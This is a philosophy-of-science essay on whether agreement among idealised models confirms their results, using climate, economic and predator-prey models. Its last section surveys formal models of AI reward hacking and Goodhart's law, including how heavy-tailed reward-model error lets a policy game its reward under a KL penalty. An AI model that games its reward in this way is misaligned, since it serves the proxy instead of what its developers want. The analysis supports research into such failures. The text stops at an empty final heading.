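This conclusion doesn't follow. The investigator may be in either room, so she has to allow for both possibilities: that both people saw the murder (Room B) and that the second person will name someone else (Room A). These can't both be true, but that only makes them competitors, as the third condition requires. The same argument would exclude Brownian motion, where H is false if a vital force is the sole cause, and the rival is false if molecules are the cause. A physicist who doesn't know which is true can still consider both.

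The unsure scientist's position is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that one model has put climate sensitivity above 2°C, and that she thinks there are only three possibilities:

| Possibility | Before the second model | After it agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Both models are adequate | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| The result depends on the first model's treatment of clouds, so the second won't yield it | 0.30 | 0 |
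| Both models share an error that produces the result anyway | 0.40 | 0.57 |

All five conditions can hold here, and H, the possibility in the first row, becomes more probable. But the probability of a shared error rises in the same proportion, because the agreement was equally likely under either possibility.

The scientist mainly wants to know whether sensitivity is above 2°C. Suppose she gives this an even chance if either the models share an error or the first model's treatment of clouds distorted its result. The probability that sensitivity is above 2°C then rises from 0.65 to 0.71 when the second model agrees.

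But she may have had a different rival in mind. Perhaps she thought that the first model might have reached the correct answer because it treated clouds correctly, and that the second model would therefore miss it. If this rival is true, sensitivity is above 2°C, so the probability that it is above 2°C starts at 0.80. When the second model agrees, that probability *falls* to 0.71. She had trusted the first model partly because of its treatment of clouds, and now a model with what she considers the wrong treatment has given the same answer. This makes a shared error more likely.

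The probability of H rises from 0.30 to 0.43 in both versions. Harris says that confirming H also confirms each of its parts, including the occurrence claim about the world. The second version is a counterexample, because H becomes more probable while the occurrence claim becomes less probable. Her dilemma therefore doesn't hold for someone who is unsure, but Schupbach's account still doesn't guarantee the support for the occurrence claim that modellers want. Removing a rival supports that claim only if the result was less likely to be true under that rival than under the possibilities that remain.

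The implication claim avoids this difficulty. In her 2021 thesis, Harris allowed that the account might work when the hypothesis is a robust theorem. If H is the claim that the core yields the result, and the rival is the claim that the result needs assumption A, both concern what follows in the models, so nobody has to assume that the models are adequate for anything else.

### The same analysis for models and experiments

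Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*, argues more generally that agreement among models and agreement among experiments should be analysed in the same way. To find out how fast an object is moving after falling for one second, a physicist can point a radar gun at it or calculate its speed from a model. Either way, an answer of about 10 metres per second can be evidence, as long as there is good reason to trust the gun or the model. The rules of probability are the same for both kinds of evidence.

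For any two pieces of evidence, the rules give

joint likelihood ratio = first ratio × second ratio × (S given H) / (S given not-H)

S is the probability of getting both results divided by the product of their separate probabilities. It is above 1 if the results tend to occur together and 1 if they are independent.

The formula agrees with the opening example, where each model had a likelihood ratio of 2 and models that were bound to agree provided no more evidence than a single model. For two such models, S is 0.8/0.8² = 1.25 if the hypothesis is true and 0.4/0.4² = 2.5 if it is false, so the joint ratio is 2 × 2 × (1.25/2.5) = 2.

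The formula also works in Room A. Each person names the suspect with probability 0.4 if he is guilty and 0.15 if he isn't, a likelihood ratio of about 2.67. The S terms reduce the joint ratio for two people from about 7.1 to 6. A ratio of 6 raises the odds of guilt from 1:4 to 6:4, a probability of 60 per cent. So this approach can explain the agreement's value where Schupbach's can't, without a hypothesis about why the witnesses agree.

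Dethier uses it to answer Cartwright's objection that rival models can't all be right. The S terms depend on how the models' results are related, not on whether their assumptions are compatible. Newton's physics and general relativity contradict each other, yet for many purposes both give extremely accurate answers. Harris could reply that physicists already know when the two theories will agree, as in Room B, so checking one against the other adds nothing. That is fair for physicists today, but it wouldn't apply to someone who had to do the calculation to find out whether the theories agree.

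Dethier's conclusion seems correct, but it doesn't settle the difficult part of the dispute. The formula applies to any two findings, however unreliable, and its answer depends entirely on the probabilities put into it. For the falling object, there is good reason to think the model's answer is connected to the truth. If objects fell at a different rate, physicists would have noticed long ago and would now be using a different model. Krugman's model of factories and regions has no comparable history.

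Dethier accepts that robustness analysis is usually harder with models than with measurements. Dethier's reason is that the more scientists know about something, the more a new model of it has to get right, and the harder it is to build one that is really different. Measurement, by contrast, gets easier with knowledge. For example, Perrin could use the jiggling of grains to estimate Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, only because Einstein had worked out how the two were connected. Scientists are therefore most likely to have many competing models of the things they understand least, where they also have the least basis for judging how much weight to give any one model's result.

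## 2016 to 2026: whether a derivation can count as evidence

Dethier's formula treats each model's result as evidence, but standard probability theory seems to give a derivation no weight. Whether assumptions imply a result is a matter of logic, like whether 1,591 is prime, and the theory gives every truth of logic a probability of 1 from the start. Most people can't see at a glance that 1,591 is 37 × 43, but someone who obeyed the theory's rules perfectly would already know it, along with everything else that follows from her beliefs. Philosophers call such a person logically omniscient.

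Learning something that already has a probability of 1 changes nothing. If L is a truth of logic and H is any hypothesis,

P(H given L) = P(H and L) / P(L) = P(H) / 1 = P(H)

In *The epistemic status of derivational robustness* (2025), McLoone, Orzack and Sober object that a logically omniscient modeller would learn nothing from a new derivation, such as the 2002 one in which Ottaviano and his co-authors reached Krugman's result without iceberg costs. According to Lehtinen, they argue that existing accounts of confirmation by robustness have modellers learn from tautologies, and so fail to show that anyone gains knowledge. On Schupbach's account, for example, a new derivation matters because it might have failed, but an omniscient modeller would have known that it couldn't fail.

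The objection also applies to the economist who gave a probability of 0.5 to the claim that Krugman's core is enough for his result. If she had been omniscient, she would have had to give it 0 or 1. Lehtinen replies that omniscient modellers would know every result in advance and so have no reason to study robustness, whereas real modellers have to work the results out. He is right about real modellers, but he doesn't say which rules they should follow instead. McLoone, Orzack and Sober invite proposals for non-standard rules.

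### Einstein and the orbit of Mercury

The philosopher Daniel Garber had proposed a way to relax the standard rules in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983). He was addressing a problem that arises even for successful theories such as general relativity. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein derived the extra rotation from general relativity, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But they were already certain of the astronomical data, so under the standard rules the data could not raise the theory's probability. They had, however, just learned that the theory implied the data.

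Garber treated "the theory implies the data" as a separate statement that a scientist can be unsure about. Until somebody does the derivation, the scientist can give this statement a probability between 0 and 1. She still has to be consistent in simple ways, such as being certain of the data if she is certain of the theory and certain that it implies the data.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physicist in 1914 thinks there is a 0.4 probability that the theory implies the observed orbit and a 0.6 probability that it implies a different one, in which case it is false. If it implies the observed orbit, she gives it an even chance of being true. Her probability for the theory is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 before the derivation, and it rises to 0.5 once the derivation shows that the theory implies the observed orbit.

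Deriving Mercury's orbit can raise the theory's probability because the orbit had already been measured. If nobody had observed Mercury, deriving an orbit for it would not have counted for or against the theory. So a derivation can be a reason to believe something about the world if it shows how existing data bear on a theory. Garber showed that this way of assigning probabilities is consistent, but he did not show that a derivation must always raise a theory's probability. Anyone who applies the idea to idealised models therefore has to explain why a derivation should raise the probability in that case.

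### From a measured result to one nobody can measure yet

Lehtinen (2016), in *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness*, looked for the relevant data among a model's other results. He agreed with Orzack and Sober that deriving a result a second time does not change how well it fits the measurements of that same result. But models usually have many results, and data that support one of them may also support another. For a climate model, the support would pass along a chain:

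temperature records → past warming in the model → greenhouse core → future warming in the model

Lehtinen calls this indirect confirmation, because the forecast of future warming does not itself imply anything about the records.

He takes his example of the general idea from Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin. The theory of continental drift implies that the magnetic poles change position relative to the continents, and that the climate of any place has changed over time. In the 1950s, scientists found that lava on the ocean floor had set in streaks whose direction depended on when it erupted. This supported the claim about the poles and, through the theory of drift, the claim about climates. A rival theory held that the continents had never moved but were once joined by land bridges that had since vanished. It could explain why Africa and South America have similar animals and plants, but it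 gained no support from the lava.

In 1997 the philosopher Samir Okasha objected that this kind of reasoning can support any claim. It assumes that evidence for a claim supports any theory that implies the claim, and that evidence for a theory supports whatever the theory implies. If we add "the moon is made of green cheese" to the theory of drift, the combined theory still implies the streaks in the lava. The streaks then support the combined theory, and therefore also the claim about the moon. Lehtinen (2017), in *Derivational Robustness and Indirect Confirmation*, answers that evidence should support only the parts of a theory needed to derive it, which excludes the claim about the moon.

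This rules out the cheese example, but indirect confirmation can fail even when nobody has added anything irrelevant. For example, the theory that a card drawn from an ordinary pack is the ace of hearts implies both that it is a heart and that it is an ace. Learning that the card is red but isn't the ace of diamonds raises the probability of the theory from 1 in 52 to 1 in 25, and also makes it more probable that the card is a heart. But it lowers the probability that the card is an ace from about 8 per cent to 4 per cent.

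McLoone (2023) argues in *How to Think About Indirect Confirmation* that the inference is unsound in general but can work when the theory and its consequences are probabilistically related in the right way. In one of his examples, Kepler used data about Mars's elliptical orbit to justify a claim about the Earth's, which is reasonable if the two orbits have a common cause. For climate models, the corresponding requirement is that past and future warming both come from the core.

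Robustness analysis can help to check whether a model's past and future warming depend on the same assumptions. Past warming might depend on two assumptions and future warming on two others, in which case the temperature records would be no reason to trust the forecast. The more auxiliary assumptions modellers can replace while still obtaining both results, the more likely it is that both results come from the assumptions they kept.

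Suppose, again with invented figures, that the records raise the probability of future warming from 0.5 to 0.8 if the two results rest on the same core, and leave it at 0.5 if they don't. A modeller who gives a shared core a probability of 0.4 should then put the probability of future warming at 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62. If further derivations raise that 0.4 to 0.7, the probability of future warming rises to 0.71. She has taken no new temperature readings, but she has learned that the old ones matter more to the forecast than she thought. Without any readings, the forecast would have stayed at 0.5 however many models agreed.

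The same reasoning can reduce how much a model's known failures count against its forecasts. In the climate models that the IPCC assessed in 2007, Arctic summer sea ice melted more slowly than it did in reality. Lehtinen argues that this failure counts less against a model's forecast of warming if modellers can trace the error to the sea ice component and derive the warming without it. But if they showed that the warming depended on the same assumptions as the faulty sea ice simulation, the forecast would become less credible.

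In 2017 Lehtinen added that robustness can connect a result to data that had seemed irrelevant to it. Suppose one model matches the temperature records and another matches the measured height of the tropopause, the boundary above which the air stops getting colder with height. If only the first model has produced a particular forecast, the tropopause data have no known connection with that forecast. Deriving the forecast from the second model as well establishes a connection.

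Lehtinen compares this process to Sherlock Holmes's method of eliminating suspects, and admits that it can identify the wrong one. Two results may depend on a combination of assumptions, or on a hidden assumption that takes a different form in each model, such as the assumption built into every supermarket model that no shoppers would leave. Lehtinen answers that modellers can discover hidden assumptions, and can remove the core to see whether the results still hold. The second suggestion is more useful because a modeller can act on it without first guessing the hidden assumption.

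### Assumptions that start with no chance of being true

McLoone also objects on the basis of the assumptions that never get replaced. According to Lehtinen, McLoone argues that an assumption known to be false cannot be confirmed, and so cannot pass support on to anything else. Suppose every climate model in a family shares the greenhouse core C and an assumption A about clouds that is known to be false. The probability that C and A are both true is zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise it.

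Lehtinen considers this too restrictive, since it would mean that no idealised model could ever be confirmed. He argues that what matters is whether the results need A, not how far A is from the truth. A modeller may have good reason to think she could derive both results without A, even though nobody has done so yet. The data can then support the forecast to some extent, despite a small remaining probability that A is responsible. Lehtinen describes this as only a preliminary outline.

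The outline can work, but only if the support goes to C alone. Lehtinen's own derivation assigns it to C and A together, and McLoone is right that this combination can't gain any. If the modeller instead gives a probability of 0.9 to the claim that C produces the results without A, the data can raise the probability of C through that possibility, though the remaining 0.1 limits the increase. A family of models whose remaining false assumptions might well be responsible for its results can therefore pass on very little support.

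### Two rules for revising beliefs about a model

In 2026 Lehtinen proposed two rules for modellers who are not omniscient. In both, X is any component of a model and R is the result:

- **Confirmation rule:** if a modeller derives R from a new combination of assumptions that includes X, she should become more confident that R depends on X.
- **Disconfirmation rule:** if she derives R from a combination that does not include X, she should become less confident that R depends on X. If X is one of the assumptions used earlier in this family of models, her confidence should fall to zero.

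He applies these rules to the Volterra principle. The core is that predators and prey affect each other's growth in opposite directions. In his simplified version, the original model also assumed that prey can't hide (A₁), that the growth of the predator population doesn't depend on how crowded it is (A₂), and that the poison affects both species proportionally (A₃). Modellers later let the prey hide and still derived the principle. The second rule implies that A₁ is not needed. The first implies that the modeller should be more confident that the principle depends on the core, and also on A₂ and A₃, since all three appear in the new derivation.

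The effect is easier to see with invented probabilities. Suppose the modeller thinks that, besides the core, the principle needs either one of the three auxiliaries or none:

| What the principle needs besides the core | Before letting prey hide | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| A₁, prey can't hide | 0.30 | 0 |
| A₂, crowding doesn't affect predator growth | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| A₃, the poison is proportional | 0.10 | 0.14 |

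The new derivation rules out the possibility that the principle needs A₁, and that possibility's probability of 0.30 is shared among the others in proportion to their own probabilities. The probability that the core is enough rises, but so does the probability that the principle needs A₂, even though the modeller has learned nothing directly about A₂. Lehtinen accepts this but points out that a later derivation may show that A₂ is unnecessary too, as further studies have partly done.

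But A₂ becomes more probable only because the table assumes that the principle needs at most one auxiliary. Suppose instead that the modeller allows for any number and treats the need for each as independent, with the same probabilities as before. The probability that the core is enough is then initially 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.50. Removing A₁ raises it to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while the probability that A₂ is needed stays at 0.20. The confirmation rule is therefore too strong in requiring confidence in *every* retained component to rise. In both versions, however, the probability that the core is enough rises, which is the increase that defenders of robustness care about.

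Lehtinen interprets his probabilities as beliefs about whether a component is needed for a result, whereas the robust theorem says that the core is enough to produce it, other things equal. To show that the core is needed, modellers have to remove it, as climate modellers do when they run their models without the rise in greenhouse gases. Lehtinen counts these runs in favour of the theorem, and says that if the observed warming had still appeared in them, evidence for the core would no longer have supported that result.

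The rules have two preconditions, which exclude trivial cases. The modeller must not already know that some component implies the result by itself, and she must have thought that at least one of the assumptions she removes might be necessary. As in Lehtinen's reply to Harris, she learns more if she had suspected the assumption more, and also if she had trusted the core less. If A₁ had started at 0.60 in the table and "nothing" at 0.20, removing A₁ would have raised "nothing" to 0.50.

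If a modeller adds the claim that the moon is made of green cheese to Volterra's assumptions, the new combination still implies the principle. The confirmation rule alone would therefore make her more confident that the principle depends on the claim. The disconfirmation rule prevents this, because Volterra had already derived the principle without the claim.

They have a less obvious consequence for climate models. Lloyd had counted the measurements that support each model's cloud rule as part of the case for the greenhouse core. Lehtinen argues that once a second model produces the same warming with a different cloud rule, robustness no longer lets evidence for the first rule add support for the warming result, because the result doesn't depend on that rule. If the two rules overlap, evidence for the part they share still counts. Lehtinen seems right about what agreement adds. But he also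 agrees with Lloyd that evidence for the cloud rules should affect scientists' overall confidence, since some of the remaining false assumptions could still be responsible for the result.

#### The dispute with Schupbach

Lehtinen thinks Schupbach's account, unlike these rules, works only in trivial cases. Schupbach requires the hypothesis to make the next detection of the result almost certain. Lehtinen objects that a modeller could be almost certain of deriving the result again only if she already believed that the assumption she was about to change didn't matter.

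This confuses two different expectations. Schupbach's modeller has to be almost certain of the result *if the hypothesis is true*, but she may doubt the hypothesis. In the table, if the principle needs nothing besides the core, it is certain to survive when prey can hide. But the modeller gives that hypothesis a probability of only 0.40, and the probability that the principle will survive is 0.70. She can learn from the derivation because 0.70 is below 1. The physicist who tested powdered minerals was in the same position. She was sure they would move if molecules were the cause, but gave only a 0.4 probability to their moving.

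Lehtinen's criticism does apply to a vaguer hypothesis. Someone who claims only that the core contributes to the principle, perhaps with help from A₁, can't be almost certain that the principle will survive without A₁. To use Schupbach's account, then, a modeller needs a hypothesis definite enough to rule out help from the assumption she is testing.

#### What the rules leave to the data

The rules by themselves provide only what Lehtinen calls non-empirical confirmation, a justified change of belief about what follows from what. To learn about real predators or temperatures, a modeller also needs data on some component or result of her models. Lehtinen's chain of indirect confirmation then determines how much else those data support. He concedes that even with data, the support is incremental and indirect and may never be very strong.

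One chain he describes leads from old data back to the core. If robustness strengthens the link between the core and a result that already matches observations, those observations should support the core more than they did before. An early version of the article calculates this increase in support by giving the old data a probability of 1 while letting their probability given the core increase. The ordinary rules of probability don't allow both, because if the data have a probability of 1, their probability given the core must also be 1. Garber's approach avoids the problem because the modeller learns a new implication rather than new data.

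### Traders as particles and as genes

Casini and Landes (2022), in *Confirmation by Robustness Analysis*, argue that agreement can provide confirmation even among models that seem especially unlikely to provide it. They call a model minimal if it is highly idealised, does not start from well-confirmed laws, and does not represent any particular system. Schelling's checkerboard is their standard example, but their main case comes from finance.

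The traditional theory of financial markets assumes that all traders have the same rational expectations. Prices then reflect everything traders know, and only news can change prices. The theory correctly predicts that the direction of price changes is hard to forecast. But extreme daily changes are more common than they would be under a bell curve, and calm and turbulent periods tend to persist. The traditional theory has difficulty explaining regularities like these, which economists call the stylised facts of finance.

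Two simulations reproduce them with traders who differ from one another. In the first, by Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi, traders resemble particles in a fluid that changes state. Some buy when an asset's price is below its underlying value and sell when it is above. Others, called chartists, follow trends and one another's opinions. Traders switch to whichever group is more profitable, and prices become turbulent when the share of chartists passes a critical value. The second simulation, by Brian Arthur, Blake LeBaron and their colleagues, resembles natural selection. Each trader has 100 rules for forecasting prices, and regularly discards unsuccessful rules and recombines successful ones.

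The simulations have different rules for setting prices, and traders interact directly only in the first. But both rely on differences among traders that feed on themselves. Casini and Landes ask whether this agreement supports the hypothesis that differences among traders are *necessary* for the stylised facts in real markets. They answer with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which claims bear on the probability of which others. For each simulation it contains these links:

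differences are necessary → this kind of difference fits the facts → the simulation reproduces the facts ← the auxiliary assumptions are realistic

The argument depends mostly on the first arrow. If differences among traders are necessary for the stylised facts, some kind of difference must be compatible with those facts, because they occur. Casini and Landes infer that any particular kind of difference is then more likely to be compatible with the facts than it would be if identical traders could also produce them. They acknowledge that the increase could be rather small and do not try to estimate how much confirmation results.

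The support may be very small, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5. A given kind of difference fits the facts with probability 0.5 if the hypothesis is true and 0.4 if it is false, and the auxiliary assumptions have a 0.2 chance of being realistic. A simulation with realistic auxiliaries reproduces the facts if and only if its kind of difference fits them, while one with unrealistic auxiliaries has a 0.2 chance of reproducing them regardless. One successful simulation then raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.52, and a second with independent auxiliaries raises it to 0.54.

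#### When variety gives less support

Casini and Landes find that when the auxiliaries of different models are not independent, keeping the same auxiliaries in a second simulation can confirm a hypothesis more than varying them does, even though varying them seems the obvious choice. They adapted their network from the work of Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, who showed in 2003 that varied evidence does not always confirm more.

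The same invented market shows how this can happen. In every case in the table below, both simulations succeed, and each represents a different way that traders vary. The entries give the final probability of the hypothesis.

| Chance that unrealistic auxiliaries yield the facts anyway | Independent auxiliaries | Same auxiliaries in both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.540 | 0.562 |
| 0.8 | 0.514 | 0.508 |

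In the first row, unrealistic auxiliaries usually fail. If one set succeeds twice, it is more likely to be realistic, which makes both successes more informative. With two separate sets, each has passed only one test. In the second row, even unrealistic auxiliaries usually succeed, so a second success is a poor sign that the set is realistic, and it is better not to depend on the same set twice. All four entries are above 0.5, so agreement never counts against the hypothesis here. In the first row, using different sets adds less support than using the same set twice.

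Lehtinen rejects the comparison with repeated experiments because a repeated measurement may give a different answer, whereas a modeller who derives a result again from exactly the same assumptions must get the same one and learns nothing. He is right about exact repetition. If the second simulation in the table had been an exact copy of the first, the hypothesis would have stayed at 0.52. But the second simulation keeps only the auxiliaries fixed and changes how traders differ, so it could have failed. A simulation that uses random numbers could also fail when rerun with new ones. Casini and Landes's conclusion therefore holds for families of models that keep some assumptions and vary others, as most do.

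Neither simulation's success shows that the stylised facts require differences among traders. The evolutionary model provides a better test, because its modellers also ran it with slow learning. Under those conditions, traders gradually dropped the chartist strategies, and prices looked the same as they would if all traders were identical and rational. This suggests that, at least in that model, the stylised facts depend on persistent differences among traders. Both simulations share other false assumptions, such as that every trader holds just one stock and one bond. On Casini and Landes's account, a model of identical traders that reproduced the facts would count against the hypothesis, and several such models would count against it more strongly the less their auxiliary assumptions depended on one another.

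## Models of AI systems that optimise a flawed measure, 2018 to 2026

Developers train many AI systems to raise a number, because they can't write down everything they want. For example, a company that wants to keep its readers well informed might train a system to collect clicks. Clicks are then a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. Several groups of theorists have built models in which a system that optimises its proxy hard damages what the proxy stands for. These models are as idealised as Schelling's board, and nobody fitted them to a deployed system.

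The idea behind these models comes from economics. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, trace it to a remark that Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. Marilyn Strathern popularised the version now known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant listed four mechanisms that could produce the effect, and other theorists have expressed some of them mathematically. The core result of the models is that the true value suffers when a system strongly optimises a proxy, though they agree on this less than a short summary suggests.

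### What the designers left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so past some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four attributes can add up to no more than 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention.

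Suppose, with invented starting values, that revenue and engagement are each 1 while diversity and well-being are each 7. The squares add up to 100, and the true value is 16. As the system shifts towards revenue and engagement, the true value rises at first, reaching 20 when all four attributes equal 5. But the proxy keeps rising until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. The true value is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

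Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete proxy, by any method, eventually lowers the true value if two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to get bad enough. If the four attributes only had to add up to 16, the system could move everything into revenue and engagement without changing the true value. Leaving attributes out of a proxy therefore causes harm in this model only if the trade-offs get worse the further the system pushes them.

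They also removed parts of the model to see whether the result survived, much as climate modellers ran their simulations without the rise in greenhouse gases. If the robot must hold constant the attributes that the proxy omits, any increase in a suitably chosen proxy also increases true value. The person can also increase true value by replacing the proxy at regular intervals, as long as the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

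### When a proxy could mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy could make things worse. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying out behaviour and receiving a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for how to behave in each situation. They called a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

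Suppose a household wants its attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned, and values each equally. A proxy that rewards a robot only for cleaning the attic is hackable, because the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the household values more. If the proxy rewards the attic and bedroom equally, it is unhackable, because no set of clean rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the household.

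The second proxy is unhackable only if the robot either always or never cleans each room. If the robot can act at random, the proxy can rank two policies in the wrong order. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom nine times in ten scores only 0.9 on the proxy, on average, but has a true value of 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the system can use any random policy, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or treat all policies as equally good, unless the true reward is constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of their second theorem. For a finite set of policies, however, this version guarantees an informative, unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward, provided that the policies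 differ along more than one dimension.

In these theorems, a proxy is hackable if some change could raise the proxy and lower the true reward, even if training never makes that change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward when the system follows some reference policy. The proxy is then hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. A recommender whose true reward started at 16 and ended at 14.1 would have done worse than its starting policy, but one that rose to 20 and then fell to 17 would not.

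### A turn at the boundary

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why the true reward might rise and then fall during training. It describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides and corners, and each reward corresponds to a direction. Training moves the policy in the direction of the proxy reward until it reaches a side, then along the boundary to a corner.

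For example, suppose a teaching program has three hours with a pupil, who can understand a topic in two hours or memorise its answers in one. The test gives one mark for each topic, whether understood or memorised, but the school values only understanding. At first, the steepest way to raise the mark is to increase both kinds of learning equally, until one topic of each fills the three hours. After that, the program can raise the mark only by replacing understanding with memorising. The pupil ends up with three memorised topics and a mark of 3, but understands none of the topics.

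If a better test gave an understood topic more than twice as many marks as a memorised one, training would turn the other way when the time ran out, and the pupil would end up understanding everything taught. Karwowski and colleagues describe a similar threshold, where a small change in the angle between the proxy and the true reward makes the policy switch abruptly to a different corner.

To see how often the true reward falls, they ran experiments in four kinds of small simulated environment, including grids and trees of decisions. They made the proxies by mixing the true reward with a random one. As they optimised the proxy more strongly, the true reward eventually fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments but not in the rest. This percentage depends on which environments and proxies they sampled, so it does not show how often real proxies fail.

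The teaching program's three hours play the same role as users' limited attention in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example. In both, the fall occurs because the system runs out of ways to raise the proxy without giving something up. The two models are therefore less independent than their different mathematics suggests, so their agreement adds less support. The 2022 and 2023 articles also share an author, Joar Skalse.

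### Errors with light and heavy tails

Other models do not involve competition for resources. In these, the proxy score is the true value plus an error, and optimisation means choosing among options with high scores. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the error was assumed to be independent in order to show that outcomes can be bad even when it is unrelated to the true value. The post says that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, as well as Skalse and colleagues, had already covered the separate argument that pursuing one goal takes resources away from another.

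If the true values of the available options and the errors in their scores independently follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), half of any score is error on average, so a score of 4 implies an expected true value of 2. The errors could instead follow a Cauchy distribution, which also has a single central peak but produces extreme values far more often.

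| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.1 |

Choosing options with higher scores keeps raising the expected true value if the error is normal. With Cauchy error, a score of 20 almost certainly comes from one huge error, because huge errors are uncommon but true values near 20 are almost non-existent.

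Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove in general that the effect of optimising a flawed score depends on the tail of its error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value returns to its average over all options as the required score rises. Extreme optimisation is then useless, but no worse on average than picking an option at random. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call useless optimisation the weak form of the law and harmful optimisation the strong form. They also trace the difference to the tail of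 the error.

Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers often train these on human feedback. People judge the model's answers, and developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour, hoping to keep the answers within the range where the reward model is accurate. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

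If the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, a penalty on KL divergence from the original model can't guarantee a good outcome. Suppose the original model gives an answer with an extreme proxy score of 10,000 once in a million times. A new model that gives this answer once in a thousand times would raise the average score by about 10, yet its KL divergence from the original would be only about 0.006. It would score much higher on the proxy with hardly any change in behaviour, and its answers may be no better.

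Optimising a flawed measure can be unsafe even when the error has a light tail, if the error depends on the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the error is zero except for middling options (true value between −1 and 1), where it follows a normal distribution with variance 4. Almost all the highest scores then belong to middling options. Kwa and colleagues state that the expected true value tends to 0 as the score rises. A direct calculation gives 1, because the best of the middling options need the least error to reach a given score. Either way, the expected true value stops growing.

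Majka and El-Mhamdi studied dependence more systematically. If the true value has variance a, the error has variance b, their covariance is c, and the two are jointly normal, then for high scores

expected true value ≈ (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × score

With a and b equal to 1 and c equal to 0, this gives the one half in the table above. Majka and El-Mhamdi state the formula for a larger than b, but for jointly normal quantities it holds whenever a + c is positive, meaning the proxy and the true value are positively correlated overall. In this setting, a proxy that is useful at the start stays useful however strongly a system optimises it. They call this the benign case because the true value keeps rising even though the correlation weakens among the highest scores. In the example from the table, the correlation is about 0.71 over all options and about 0.27 among options that score above 4.

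They also construct a case of the strong law, where the expected true value falls to its minimum. The true value averages 1 and is never below 0, and large errors occur mainly when it is small. Given a score above 100, the expected true value is about 0.0001 in one version and about 0.000001 in another where the error has a lighter tail. A lighter tail therefore makes the outcome worse here, so even the lesson that heavy tails are the danger depends on how the error and the true value are related.

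### The theorem that survives

These models do not all derive one result from one core.

| Source | What happens to the true value | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Falls below any chosen level | Worsening trade-offs with omitted attributes that can get bad enough |
| Skalse and colleagues | Could fall when the proxy rises | A rich enough set of policies |
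| Karwowski and colleagues | Falls from its peak in some experiments | A large enough angle between the proxy and the true reward |
| Kwa and colleagues | Returns to the average | Independent error with a heavy tail |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi, strong case | Falls to its minimum | Large errors that go with low true values |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi, benign case | Keeps rising | Jointly normal value and error |

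The benign case shares the models' common core but does not produce the harm, so the claim that strongly optimising a proxy harms what it stands for is not a robust theorem. Restricting the claim to imperfect proxies does not help, because the normal proxy in the benign case is also imperfect.

A narrower claim still holds. Other things equal, optimising a proxy harder will eventually lower the true value if the options with the very highest scores get them mostly from something other than the true value, and are worse on average than options with merely high scores. This is nearly a tautology, and its content comes from the conditions that theorists have shown to be sufficient: worsening trade-offs with whatever the proxy omits, heavy-tailed errors, and errors that favour mediocre or bad options. Räz was able to replace a list of agreeing predator-prey models with one general proof, but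 none of these articles offers a proof that covers all three conditions. Applying the claim to a real system requires finding out which condition holds there.

Most of the models also assume that nobody corrects the proxy or stops the system while it is optimising, which is as easy to miss as the constant number of shoppers in the supermarket models. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell drop this assumption, harm is no longer guaranteed, and Karwowski and colleagues prove that stopping training early enough can also avoid the fall. The surviving theorem therefore applies best to systems that run without human intervention.

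### From simulated judges to deployed systems

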